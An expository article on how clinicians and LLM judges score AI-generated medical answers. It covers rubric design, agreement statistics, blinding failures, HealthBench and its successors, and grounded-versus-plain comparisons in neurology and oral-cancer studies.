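# How clinicians rate AI-generated medical answers on verifiability, actionability and safety

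## What clinicians are asked to score

Large language models (LLMs) are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that write answers to questions. Doctors and patients now ask them medical questions, and researchers often ask practising clinicians to rate the answers. The clinician reads a case and an answer, then scores the answer on several qualities, usually on a fixed scale from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale). Verifiability is whether a reader can trace the claims to published sources. Actionability is whether a doctor could use the answer to make a decision, and safety concerns what might happen if somebody followed it. Many studies compare a system that uses published sources with the same model answering without them, to see whether the sources raise the scores.

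### Why exam results were not enough

Early tests of medical LLMs relied heavily on multiple-choice exams, because each question has one right answer and a computer can mark thousands of them. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, reported that Flan-PaLM, a Google model, scored 67.6% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. This was more than 17 points above the previous best. But when the team had people read the model's free-text answers, the readers found important gaps. The team proposed rating such answers on separate axes, including factuality, precision, possible harm and bias. Further tuning produced Med-PaLM, which did better but still fell short of clinicians.

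A model can pass a multiple-choice exam and still write a poor answer, because the exam records only which option the model picked. The score doesn't measure whether the model would omit a warning or invent a dose when writing its own answer. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that accuracy figures miss much of what matters clinically in free text, and they expect human raters to remain the standard for the near future.

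Google's next model, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on MedQA. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) use that score to argue that accuracy is no longer the bottleneck. They say clinicians will not act on a recommendation they cannot check, however well the model did in exams. But a good exam score is weak evidence of how well a model answers an open case at length, so accuracy may still be a problem where nobody has measured it. Their point about checking holds even if accuracy is still a problem.

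By then, rating on several axes had become normal. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) had physicians compare Med-PaLM 2's answers with those of other physicians, one quality at a time. On recall of medical knowledge, the raters chose the model's answer about 80% of the time and the physician's about 9%, and rated the rest as ties. Lay people separately rated a smaller set of answers.

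The best-known comparison of that year came from Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 patient questions from Reddit and had licensed health professionals compare ChatGPT's replies with those physicians had posted. The raters preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, according to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, and rated it higher for both quality and empathy. But physicians' forum posts are easy to improve on. Assessors in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* later scored physicians' Reddit replies on ten qualities, and at least 45% of the ratings were negative on nine of them. Physicians did better than ChatGPT on harder questions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which covers complex drug queries from health professionals, evaluators found factual errors three to eight times as often in ChatGPT's answers as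 in physicians'. Because the results can differ this much between sets of questions, it is important to look closely at what the raters saw and what the form asked.

### Five dimensions, and what the marks mean

Ahmed and colleagues gave neurologists in Göttingen a form with five dimensions, for answers about rare neuromuscular diseases. The questions, and the meanings attached to marks of 1, 3 and 5, were these:

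| Dimension | Question | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Can each clinical claim be traced to a specific, identifiable published source? | No claims traceable | About half sourced | Every claim traceable |
| Actionability | Is the information "sufficient and well-supported" enough for a clinical decision, with no further literature search? | Requires complete verification | Partially actionable | Fully actionable |
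| Temporal precision | Are there specific time windows for onset, progression milestones and clinical trajectory, anchored to evidence? | No temporal context | Vague or inconsistent timelines | Explicit time windows with cited milestones |
| Non-expert safety | How safe is the answer if a non-specialist GP followed it without further expert advice? | Could lead to patient harm | Mostly safe | Fully safe, with caveats and referral triggers |
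| Completeness | Does the answer cover the key competing diagnoses, treatments, contraindications and monitoring? | Dangerously incomplete | Moderately complete | Exhaustive |

The "non-expert" whom raters had to imagine was a general practitioner, who can examine the patient, order a blood test and recognise a drug that does not belong. A patient reading the same text at home can do none of this. To earn the top mark, an answer must include referral triggers, meaning signs that should make the GP send the patient to a specialist. The form has no question about safety for patients or other members of the public (lay-reader safety).

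The same score also means different things on different dimensions. A 3 for safety means "mostly safe", which sounds acceptable, while a 3 for verifiability means that roughly half the claims have no source. A one-point gain is therefore not equivalent across dimensions, and an average over all five would be hard to interpret.

The criteria also partly overlap, because citations can raise three of the five scores. They count towards verifiability, towards actionability because it includes "well-supported", and towards temporal precision because a 5 requires cited milestones. This is defensible, since a doctor who trusts the source may be readier to act, but it means the five scores are not independent.

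The raters were also instructed to pick one factual claim per case, try to confirm it in PubMed (the main database of biomedical papers), and record the result and how many seconds the check took.

### The same words in other studies

Completeness has more than one meaning in these studies. *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) tested models in nine languages and scored their free-text answers for completeness from 1 to 5, using an expert-checked reference answer and a rubric based on the Med-PaLM work. An answer earns a 5 if it contains all the essential information, even if it is short. In the Göttingen study a 5 meant exhaustive, so three sentences with the right diagnosis and treatment could get full marks in *HealMed* but a middling mark in Göttingen. A score of 1 means an answer is of little or no use in *HealMed*, but dangerous in the Göttingen study. *HealMed* also uses "completeness"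 to describe translations, where it means that nothing was omitted or added in translating from English.

Raters can apply even a detailed rubric differently. The HealMed team used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, and had medical experts score a small subset as a check. On 45 answers in Japanese, the experts' mean completeness score was 4.20 and the judge's was 3.44, although both were given the same definitions.

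The meaning of actionability varies even more. Tam and colleagues list the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), whose version for printed material rates leaflets and similar texts for how understandable and actionable they are. A text is actionable on this tool if the patient can tell from it what to do. "Take the tablet with food, and ring the clinic if you get a rash" scores well, even though it cites no references. The same sentence scores badly on the Göttingen form, because a neurologist deciding whether to prescribe the tablet would have to look things up.

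The meaning of actionability varies even within the neurology study. Ahmed and colleagues also had LLM judges score the answers on the same five dimensions, but the judges' instructions define actionability by concrete next steps, dosing, monitoring and referral criteria. An answer could include all of these and still leave a clinician needing a literature search.

In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) collected 71 studies in which people rated medical answers by LLMs. They had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity depending on how each study defined it, and five studies gave no definitions. Readers therefore need to see the question on the rating form before they can compare a claim that a system "improves actionability" with another study's result.

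### How these evaluations usually run

Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies and sorted the qualities they found into 17 dimensions under five headings, whose initials spell the framework's name, QUEST: quality (whether the information is right, relevant and complete), understanding (whether the answer shows a correct reading of the question and sound reasoning), expression (whether the answer is clear and humane), safety, and trust. QUEST has no separate dimension for whether a reader can trace each claim to a source. The closest is fabrication, which covers invented references. Yang, Ko and Woo put the validity of evidence and sources under accuracy, and only 10 of their 71 studies looked at it. Most earlier work therefore did not score the dimension with the clearest reported gain in the neurology study. Raters may also consider it irrelevant for some kinds of answer. In the OMNI pilot,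 assessors chose "not applicable" for more than 30% of the referencing ratings for replies to Reddit questions.

The methods were often weak. Of the 142 studies, 41 (29%) said that the raters did not know who or what had written the answers, 20 (14%) said that they did, and 80 gave no information. Studies of tools meant to support clinical decisions had a median of two raters and 22 answers. Tam and colleagues note that two raters was the smallest median panel of any application they looked at, despite the high stakes, and suspect that qualified raters are hard to recruit and expensive. They recommend at least 130 answers and six raters for clinical uses. They also recommend training the raters beforehand and repeating rounds of scoring and discussion until agreement is good. The neurology study had three neurologists in its main panel and 72 different answers, more than the median study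 but far fewer than recommended.

Two years later, Yang, Ko and Woo report similar findings. Most panels had five or fewer members, and the limitation studies reported most often was raters' subjectivity. Only two studies used a validated instrument such as PEMAT alone, although some others combined several methods. The review also found that only two of the 26 studies of clinical uses asked about potential harm, and that some studies had clinicians judge whether a text was comprehensible or suitable for patients, which patients are better placed to judge.

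### What the raters compare

Studies usually compare a system that writes grounded answers with a baseline in which the same or a similar model answers only from what it learned in training. An answer is grounded if the model is given evidence to use when writing it.

Retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is one way to supply the evidence. Software cuts documents into short passages, finds the ones most similar to the question and pastes them into the model's instructions. In one arm of their experiment, Ahmed and colleagues used 3,160 to 3,960 passages of 500 characters for each pair of diseases and gave the model the ten closest matches.

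Their own system instead uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked pairs of items. One link might join "Duchenne muscular dystrophy" to "loss of independent walking", with an age of about 11 and the supporting paper's PMID (its ID number in PubMed). Their graphs hold 6,316 such links, and the model received about 181 of them per case. Because each fact is stored with its source, the model can copy the PMID into its answer.

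Blinding means hiding from the raters which system wrote each answer. It matters because beliefs about authorship change scores. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a later replication of the Reddit comparison, participants rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who wrote them. Researchers can test the blinding by asking raters to guess the source of each answer. With 36 answers, half from each system, a rater guessing at random would get about 18 right, so one who gets 30 right can evidently tell the systems apart.

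### Reading the numbers

The simplest result is the difference between the two systems' mean scores. One senior neurologist in Göttingen gave the plain baseline an average of 2.35 for verifiability and the knowledge-graph system 4.00, a difference of 1.65 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fits the data reasonably well, is 1.03 to 2.21.

Cohen's d divides that difference by the standard deviation of the scores (their typical spread), pooled over both groups. The standard deviation was about 0.92, so d is roughly 1.8. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. Cohen's d can be misleading when scores barely vary. Another neurologist on the panel gave all six baseline answers a 3 for actionability and the other system an average of 3.80. This 0.80-point gap is half the size of the first, but d is 2.68 because the scores varied so little.

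Testing five dimensions raises the chance that at least one difference will appear significant by luck. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were the same, and researchers commonly treat anything under 0.05 as significant. With five tests, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 23% if the tests were independent. Ahmed and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, separately for each neurologist. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. For example, p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.70 become corrected values, called q, of 0.02, 0.038, 0.067, 0.375 and 0.70, so the third result is no longer significant.

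These scores mean little if the raters disagree, and raw agreement overstates their consistency because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two doctors each call 80 of 100 answers safe, and they give the same verdict on 84. If they assigned those verdicts at random, they would still be expected to agree on 68. Cohen's kappa measures only the agreement beyond chance, which here is 16 answers out of a possible 32, or 0.5. For 1-to-5 scores, researchers often use a weighted version, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a small disagreement and a 1 against a 5 as a large one. The two senior neurologists reached a kappa of 0.60 on verifiability, over 11 answers.

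The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. If one rater scores three answers 2, 3 and 4, and a more lenient colleague scores them 3, 4 and 5, the two agree perfectly on the order. The version of the ICC that Ahmed and colleagues used would still be 0.67 rather than 1, because the second rater's scores are all a point higher.

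Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing data. If the observed disagreement is half the chance level, alpha is 0.5. An alpha of zero means the raters agreed no more than they would by chance, and a negative alpha means they agreed less. Ahmed and colleagues report an alpha of 0.52 for the two senior neurologists over all five dimensions pooled, which combines strong agreement on verifiability with almost none on safety.

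## Three views of what the ratings show

Researchers disagree about what clinicians' ratings of medical answers show. Some trust blinded clinicians to detect a real improvement, at least in verifiability. Others would replace the clinician's overall impression with audits and checklists. Still others think no score for a text can show that a system is reliable in the clinic. Some people hold more than one of these views.

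### Blinded ratings detect a real gain

This view starts from the checking a doctor must do before acting on an answer. Ahmed and colleagues describe a neurologist who receives an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses and must trace each claim to its source, confirm that the source supports it, and decide whether the system's confidence is justified. They estimate that a typical answer from the plain baseline makes 28 clinical claims, and that checking all of them in PubMed would take about 70 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes for a consultation. In the knowledge-graph system's answers, 37% of the claims carry a PMID that a doctor can look up in seconds, which they estimate cuts the checking time by 50–64%.

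Asking doctors in a blinded test is a sensible way to find out whether they can check an answer. All three neurologists scored the grounded answers higher for verifiability, by 1.65, 1.30 and 0.67 points. The smallest gain came from a first-year trainee, who marked answers down for citing facts that every specialist knows. Ahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that citations help most when the reader lacks that knowledge, such as a GP facing a rare disease. That is plausible, but no GP rated the answers.

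US regulators also care whether doctors can check a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance of 29 January, lists four criteria that software must meet to fall outside that definition. The fourth is that the software should enable health professionals to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that developers describe the underlying data and validation studies in plain language, and that the output identify missing patient information. One example is a program that ranks cancer drugs and identifies the full reports of the studies behind the ranking, with a short summary of each study's strength.

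This supports the premise that checking matters, but less strongly than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. They write that FDA guidance, the EU AI Act and the World Health Organization all mandate independent verification of AI recommendations. But the FDA guidance is not binding, and the fourth criterion is a condition for avoiding device regulation. A company whose software does not meet that condition can still seek to market it as a device, under FDA oversight.

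FDA also considers whether the doctor has time to check. It does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the user probably couldn't review the basis before acting. A PMID, for example, is little use to a doctor with no time to open the paper. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 version added specific language on time pressure and how automated the software is.

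Journal reviewers also ask for blinded ratings. Vishwanath and colleagues compared general-purpose LLMs with specialised clinical tools for *Nature Medicine*, and the *Peer Review File* records an anonymous reviewer's objections. In the first version, an OpenAI model graded answers on an OpenAI benchmark, and another OpenAI model was among those being compared. The reviewer wrote that the absence of any blinded physician evaluation "severely weakens confidence in the reported performance differences". The team then added a blinded panel of 12 physicians, whose ratings showed differences in the same direction as the benchmark. The reviewer replied that the human evaluation should be the primary evidence and the benchmark supplementary.

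Practising doctors have an advantage over an automated test because they can object to something that nobody thought to put on the form, as the Göttingen trainee did.

### Audits and checklists should replace impressions

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) argue that blinded physician evaluation, which many researchers consider the gold standard, relies on small panels that often come from one institution or specialty, so a different panel might reach a different result even with the same rubric. They trained an LLM called PrecepTron to imitate a panel's scoring from a small number of examples, and it reproduced the main findings of five published studies. This makes a panel's judgement easier to repeat, but if the panel was too lenient, PrecepTron's scores will be too.

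Other researchers want the score to depend less on raters' general impressions, and the neurology study contains some of the best evidence for their case. Ahmed and colleagues had three LLM judges score verifiability from the text alone. The knowledge-graph system averaged 4.59 and the plain baseline 4.34, but the judges agreed no more than expected by chance. The team then gave the judges a report stating which PMIDs existed and what the papers were about. The baseline's score fell to 1.38, the knowledge-graph system's barely changed at 4.65, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.09 to 0.89. In the first round, the judges evidently scored how well referenced the text looked.

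The neurologists did better than the unaided judges, since they scored the baseline much lower. But they were told to look up only one claim per answer, so their scores may also depend partly on how the answers looked.

Software can do some of this checking without a judge. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), models searched the medical literature and answered questions that recent Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of the evidence) also addressed. The software logs every record the model retrieves. It deducts 6 points if the answer cites anything the model did not retrieve, which is more than the 5 points it awards for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right.

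An LLM judge marks the remaining criteria, and the results again depend on the rater. When the judge first marked 30 blank answers, it treated 14 as refusals and penalised them, so Gumus reworded the criterion. A second judge from another model family later agreed with the first on 94% of decisions. Most of their disagreement concerned the penalty for citing an irrelevant source, and it was enough to change the ranking of the models. Gumus drafted the criteria himself, and physicians are still reviewing them.

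### How HealthBench works

The best-known set of physician-written criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. The company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 health conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The conversations are simulated, some by LLMs and some by people trying to expose models' mistakes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each one ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply.

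Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the value of each criterion as between −10 and 10 points. Negative points are for things a reply should not do. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the reply by checking separately whether it meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum number of positive points.

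Suppose a user writes that her father has had chest pain for an hour. The criteria might give 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance, 5 for asking what medicines he takes, and −8 for suggesting he could wait until morning. A reply that only tells her to call an ambulance gets 10 out of 15, or 67%. If it adds that he could wait if the pain eases, it loses 8 points and gets 2 out of 15, or 13%. The average over all conversations cannot fall below zero, although the score for a single reply can.

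Every HealthBench criterion also belongs to one of five categories. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) lists these as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. None of the categories is for tracing claims to sources, so HealthBench was not built to detect the gain that stands out in the neurology study.

The advantage of this method is that the grader answers narrow questions that a doctor chose in advance, and anyone can see why a reply lost marks. This works only if the questions are clear. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older assessment research, which found that vague criteria can lead raters to rely on their overall impressions.

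OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1, which averages accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. A perfect match scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5 or a little less. Gumus reports a score of 0.709 for the grader, close to the agreement between physicians.

However, the physicians did not agree closely with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) used OpenAI's set of 29,511 physician judgements and found that doctors scored 0.672 against their colleagues, while an open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 against the same doctors. An automated grader can therefore match physicians about as well as they match each other and still be wrong fairly often, if there is a right answer at all. Written criteria reduce the room for disagreement but don't remove it.

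The judgements in that set cover only HealthBench's consensus criteria, a small group that applies to many conversations. On criteria specific to one conversation, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1, so the MeditronFO team compare models only when the same grader has marked them. Changing the grader can have a large effect. Gumus cites another benchmark, WellnessBench, where it moved the pass rates of three of the four models by 9 to 22 percentage points.

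### What its successors changed

OpenAI's follow-up, HealthBench Professional, replaces simulated users with doctors. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and each contains a conversation that a physician wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each case over three phases, according to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*.

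The new version also corrects for length, because a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjusted score as s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000), where s is the original score on a scale from 0 to 1 and ℓ is the number of characters in the answer. On a 100-point scale, this subtracts about 3 points for each 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. KMed-31B's answers averaged around 4,400 characters, so it lost about 7 points and ended up with 43.1. GPT-5.6-sol's answers averaged 3,100 characters, and it scored 59.1.

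Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it. OpenAI had deliberately included more of the hardest conversations, and it was again testing its own models on its own benchmark. It is also unclear why doctors scored poorly on criteria that doctors wrote. Their answers may have left out important information, or the criteria may reward more thorough answers than most doctors would write to a colleague.

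Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of the original conversations for Japan, for example by replacing US helplines with a Japanese service, and compared the result with a plain machine translation. The 18 models ranked in much the same order on both versions, but verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria the team had modified, against 7.3% when the grader repeated the same marking. A benchmark can therefore rank models sensibly and still misjudge many individual answers, which is a problem for a doctor relying on a single answer.

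Researchers have also begun to test the criteria. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an LLM judged that 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional bundled several demands into one, and that 65.4% were misaligned or too rigid. These rates depend heavily on which LLM is the judge, so they are only a rough guide.

Errors that nobody anticipated are harder to catch with written criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether criteria could distinguish original answers from copies with invented facts inserted. On HealthBench, the two versions tied less often in conversations with more criteria, but the benefit of adding criteria soon levelled off. If no criterion mentions the dose of a drug, a wrong dose may not lower the score, though a clinician reading the whole answer might notice it.

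OpenAI also still uses human readers. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the company says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses.

### Reliability needs evidence of harm and of use

Clinician ratings and checklists both score a text. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) argue that correct benchmark answers are only part of the evidence needed for clinical use, and that the evidence should fit what the system is allowed to do. A program that explains what an MRI scan is needs to be accurate and readable. One that advises whether a patient should have a scan also needs to recognize when it is unsure. If a program drafts the order for a doctor to sign, researchers have to study how the doctor supervises the program.

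Buckley and colleagues found reason to doubt that high scores always reflect good clinical reasoning. They gave GPT-5 only the opening of each case and had PrecepTron score the answers. In 42% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 needed at most 50 tokens (about 40 words) to include the right diagnosis in a list of ten, though it put that diagnosis first in only 12%. On four of five questions about managing a patient, it reached at least 80% of the maximum mark within 50 tokens. The questions often contained the key details, which may explain part of this result. But they also suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses. A model that guesses well from so little text may miss a later detail that makes the usual treatment dangerous.

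A patient's outcome also depends on what the doctor does with the answer. In its guidance, FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Rating answers at a desk cannot measure how often either would happen. Citations might reduce the problem by making answers easier to check, or make it worse if a list of references reassures doctors and they don't open them. In a separate 2026 discussion paper, which Gumus quotes, FDA proposes testing a generative AI device as deployed, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

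The *Nature Medicine* reviewer who wanted blinded ratings also argued that benchmark scores do not establish safety or usefulness. The reviewer complained that the authors had not analysed harmful recommendations and that randomised trials already offered stronger evidence. A second reviewer asked the authors to discuss NOHARM, a clinical safety benchmark.

This position is difficult in practice because trials take time, and developers may have replaced the model before the results appear. Somebody also has to decide which systems are worth a trial, and ratings and checklists are an obvious way to choose.

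### Where the views part

If blinded ratings detect a real gain, clinicians should keep preferring grounded answers when they cannot tell which system wrote them, and new panels should find the same. Those who favour audits expect that some answers rated highly for verifiability will have citations that fail when checked, and that raters will agree more when the questions are narrower. Those who want evidence from actual use expect that two systems with similar ratings could cause quite different amounts of harm.

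Five factual questions separate these positions:

1. **Were the raters really blind, and was the baseline fair?** PMIDs in the text could give the Göttingen system away, and its baseline had no sources to cite. Fairness also matters in the 2026 study by Vollmer and colleagues, which tested models on oral-cancer guidelines with and without retrieval.
2. **Do the cited sources support the claims?** If they usually do, a high verifiability score means roughly what it appears to mean. If not, it may mostly reflect the presence of references.
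3. **Do the gains spread to actionability, timing and completeness?** Better evidence could improve all three. So could a halo effect, in which raters who like the references mark everything else up as well.
4. **Do clinicians agree on what is safe?** An average safety score is hard to interpret if each rater has a different idea of what a GP can handle.
5. **Do better ratings predict less harm?** A rating could be blind, fair and consistent, and still say little about what happens to patients.

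## Can raters be kept blind, and is the baseline fair?

Replacing systems' names with codes doesn't hide the differences between their answers. If one system puts a PubMed number after many of its claims and the other never cites anything, a rater can sort the answers into two groups within minutes. A rater who believes that sources improve medical advice then has a reason to score the cited answers higher.

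Removing the obvious clues may not keep raters blind. In *Urology consultants versus large language models* (Eckrich, Ellinger and colleagues, 2024), four urology consultants rated answers to 45 case questions. The consultants had written some of the answers, and ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and Google's Bard had written the others. The team deleted the chatbots' disclaimers about not being doctors and their advice to see one, but the raters still identified 98% of the chatbots' answers and 99% of the consultants'. Length probably helped them a lot, since the median answer was 359 characters for consultants and 2,600 for ChatGPT 4. Each rater was also reading answers by three colleagues, whose style may have been familiar.

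Raters sometimes can't tell who wrote an answer. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI-generated psychological advice from experts' advice. But 93.55% of them preferred the advice they believed an expert had written, regardless of who wrote it. That looks like bias, but they may instead have believed an expert wrote the advice because they liked it.

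### The oral-cancer guideline study

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, measured how well their blinding worked. They wrote 50 questions about the March 2021 German guideline on mouth cancer, which 24 medical societies and organisations developed. Twenty-two questions asked for facts, 17 asked how strong a recommendation or its evidence was, six asked for a clinical decision and five described a patient. Two reviewers took a reference answer to each question from the guideline.

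In the first round, in autumn 2025, six systems answered every question three times, which gave 900 answers. One was a Custom GPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 with the guideline uploaded as a PDF. Another, ConsensusGPT, was GPT-5 with access to scientific literature. The other four were open-weight models that answered without external sources. Three reviewers with expertise in oral and maxillofacial surgery scored accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity from 1 to 5, and saw only codes in place of the systems' names.

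The Custom GPT averaged 3.80 for accuracy, ConsensusGPT 3.50, and the four plain models between 2.54 and 2.86. But the Custom GPT ran on GPT-5 and the plain models did not, so its lead over them might have come from the model rather than the guideline. It also cited the guideline in 89.3% of its answers, while the plain models cited it in 6.0–25.3% of theirs, so the codes did little to hide which system wrote an answer. Its lead over ConsensusGPT, which also ran on GPT-5 and could search the literature, was not statistically significant.

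The second round, in July 2026, addressed both faults. The team ran five models (the four open-weight ones and GPT-5) with and without the guideline, under the same system prompt, so that each model served as its own baseline. For the grounded answers, software split the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens, searched them by meaning and by keyword, and gave the model the five best matches. Another program then deleted citations and mentions of supplied material from all the answers, and the team checked 50 by hand to confirm that the clinical content was intact. The experts scored 650 edited answers, which included those from the five models with and without the guideline, the Custom GPT, ConsensusGPT, and one model given exactly the right section of the guideline.

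### Experts still recognised the grounded answers

The team then asked the experts to guess, for each of the 500 answers in the five pairs, whether the model had been given the guideline. Of the 1,498 guesses, 98.5% were correct. Vollmer and colleagues conclude that the blinding failed, and they base no causal claim on the human scores.

The team suggests that some surface clues remained, and that experts can recognise grounded answers because they are more complete and more closely based on the guideline. Length was probably one of the clues. The grounded answers averaged 264 words and the plain ones 484, and the grounded answer was longer in only 4% of pairs. The team had also chosen reviewers who knew the guideline, so the reviewers may have recognised its wording.

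A correct guess doesn't prove that the score was biased. If experts recognise a grounded answer because it is right, it deserves the higher mark. Drug trials have the same difficulty, because patients who feel better often guess that they received the real drug. One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether raters gave higher marks to plain answers they mistook for grounded ones, but there were only about 22 wrong guesses here, too few to show much.

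The scores also changed between rounds. The Custom GPT's accuracy rose from 3.80 to 4.78, although its answers no longer had citations. Vollmer and colleagues call this consistent with expectation bias, meaning that the experts scored grounded answers higher because they expected them to be good. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain answers' scores rose too. The experts' average over all 650 answers was 4.41, higher than any system had scored in the first round. Even if every other grounded answer had received a 5, the plain answers, which now included GPT-5's, would still have averaged at least 3.5.

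So the experts had become more generous to everybody. Their close agreement in the second round (intraclass correlation 0.965) did not reveal this, because three raters can drift together. A score of 4 from one round or study therefore cannot safely be compared with a 4 from another, and the team compares the paired answers only within the second round.

### What the guideline added

Because the experts were not blind, the team also used an LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They gave it the question, the reference answer and each answer's text without citations, but did not tell it which answers were grounded. With the guideline, the judge's accuracy scores rose by 0.64 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80), and the experts' scores rose by 0.61 (0.49 to 0.74).

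The table below gives the judge's results for each model. The last column gives the share of answers in which the judge found invented or false content.

| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Gain | Invented or false content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 | 58% → 6% |
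| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 | 28% → 4% |

Access to the guideline nearly erased the differences between the models. The three weaker ones gained most, and the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant. Perhaps the stronger models had already learned much of the guideline in training. But a model that starts above 4 on a five-point scale also has less room to improve, and the team interprets the pattern cautiously. The pattern was weaker on 25 further questions that the team drew from the guideline's recommendations, where DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, exactly as much as Mistral, and GPT-5 gained 0.64.

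Vollmer and colleagues warn against taking reassurance from the close match between the judge and the experts, even though only the experts are known to have recognised the grounded answers. The judge came within one point of the experts on 95.7% of answers, which shows that it used the scale in much the same way, but it may also have shared their preferences. Vollmer and colleagues report no test of whether the judge could also guess which answers were grounded.

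LLM judges are known to give higher ratings to long and confident answers, but here that bias would have favoured the baseline, whose answers were nearly twice as long. When the team adjusted for length, the gain fell to 0.48 points (0.22 to 0.73) but remained significant. They consider this adjustment conservative. If having the guideline lets a model answer correctly in fewer words, brevity is one of the effects of retrieval, and adjusting for length removes part of the real benefit.

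The team puts most weight on two measures that software computed from its logs, so raters' expectations could not affect them. The five retrieved passages included the right section for 92% of the reference sections, and grounded citations, which point to material the model had received, rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. However, the team acknowledges that the baseline was certain to score zero on citations, because a model that receives no passages cannot cite them. The measures safest from bias are therefore also the least informative about whether the answers got better.

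An accuracy gain of around half a point still seems real. The models and prompts were the same, the length difference worked against the grounded answers, and the judge found a gain of 1.07 points on 20 questions about a second guideline, on a disease of the jawbone. But the team marked answers against the same document that the grounded models were given, so a plain model could have lost marks for giving newer advice than the 2021 guideline.

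### Two counts of invented content

The study also reports two sets of figures for invented content that seem to contradict each other. In the first round, the experts flagged 7.3% of the Custom GPT's answers and 1.3% of Mistral's, so the grounded system looks less safe than a small model working from memory. In the second round, the judge flagged 36% of Mistral's plain answers. Across the five models, the share of answers the judge flagged fell from 42% without the guideline to 4% with it.

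The two sets are not directly comparable. The experts' definition in the first round included invented citations, and a system that cites the guideline in 89% of its answers has many more chances to invent one. In the second round, the citations were gone, and the judge looked only for claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or that made up specifics.

The change from human raters to a machine probably explains less of the difference than the change in what the raters were looking for. The experts flagged 16.5% of the 650 answers in the second round, close to the judge's 18.2%. In the first round they had flagged an average of about 6.5% across the six systems, while rating the answers as much less accurate. They had become more generous about accuracy and stricter about invention, which makes sense only if their idea of invented content had changed. The fall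 from 42% to 4% is a fair comparison because one judge applied one definition to both kinds of answer, but it doesn't show whether 7.3% was high or low.

### Prompts and format in the neurology study

Ahmed and colleagues also hid the systems' names from the neurologists in Göttingen, and they report no blinding check. They could not have fully copied the oral-cancer team's approach, because raters can't judge whether claims are traceable once the citations are deleted. But the visible citations may have influenced the four scores other than verifiability.

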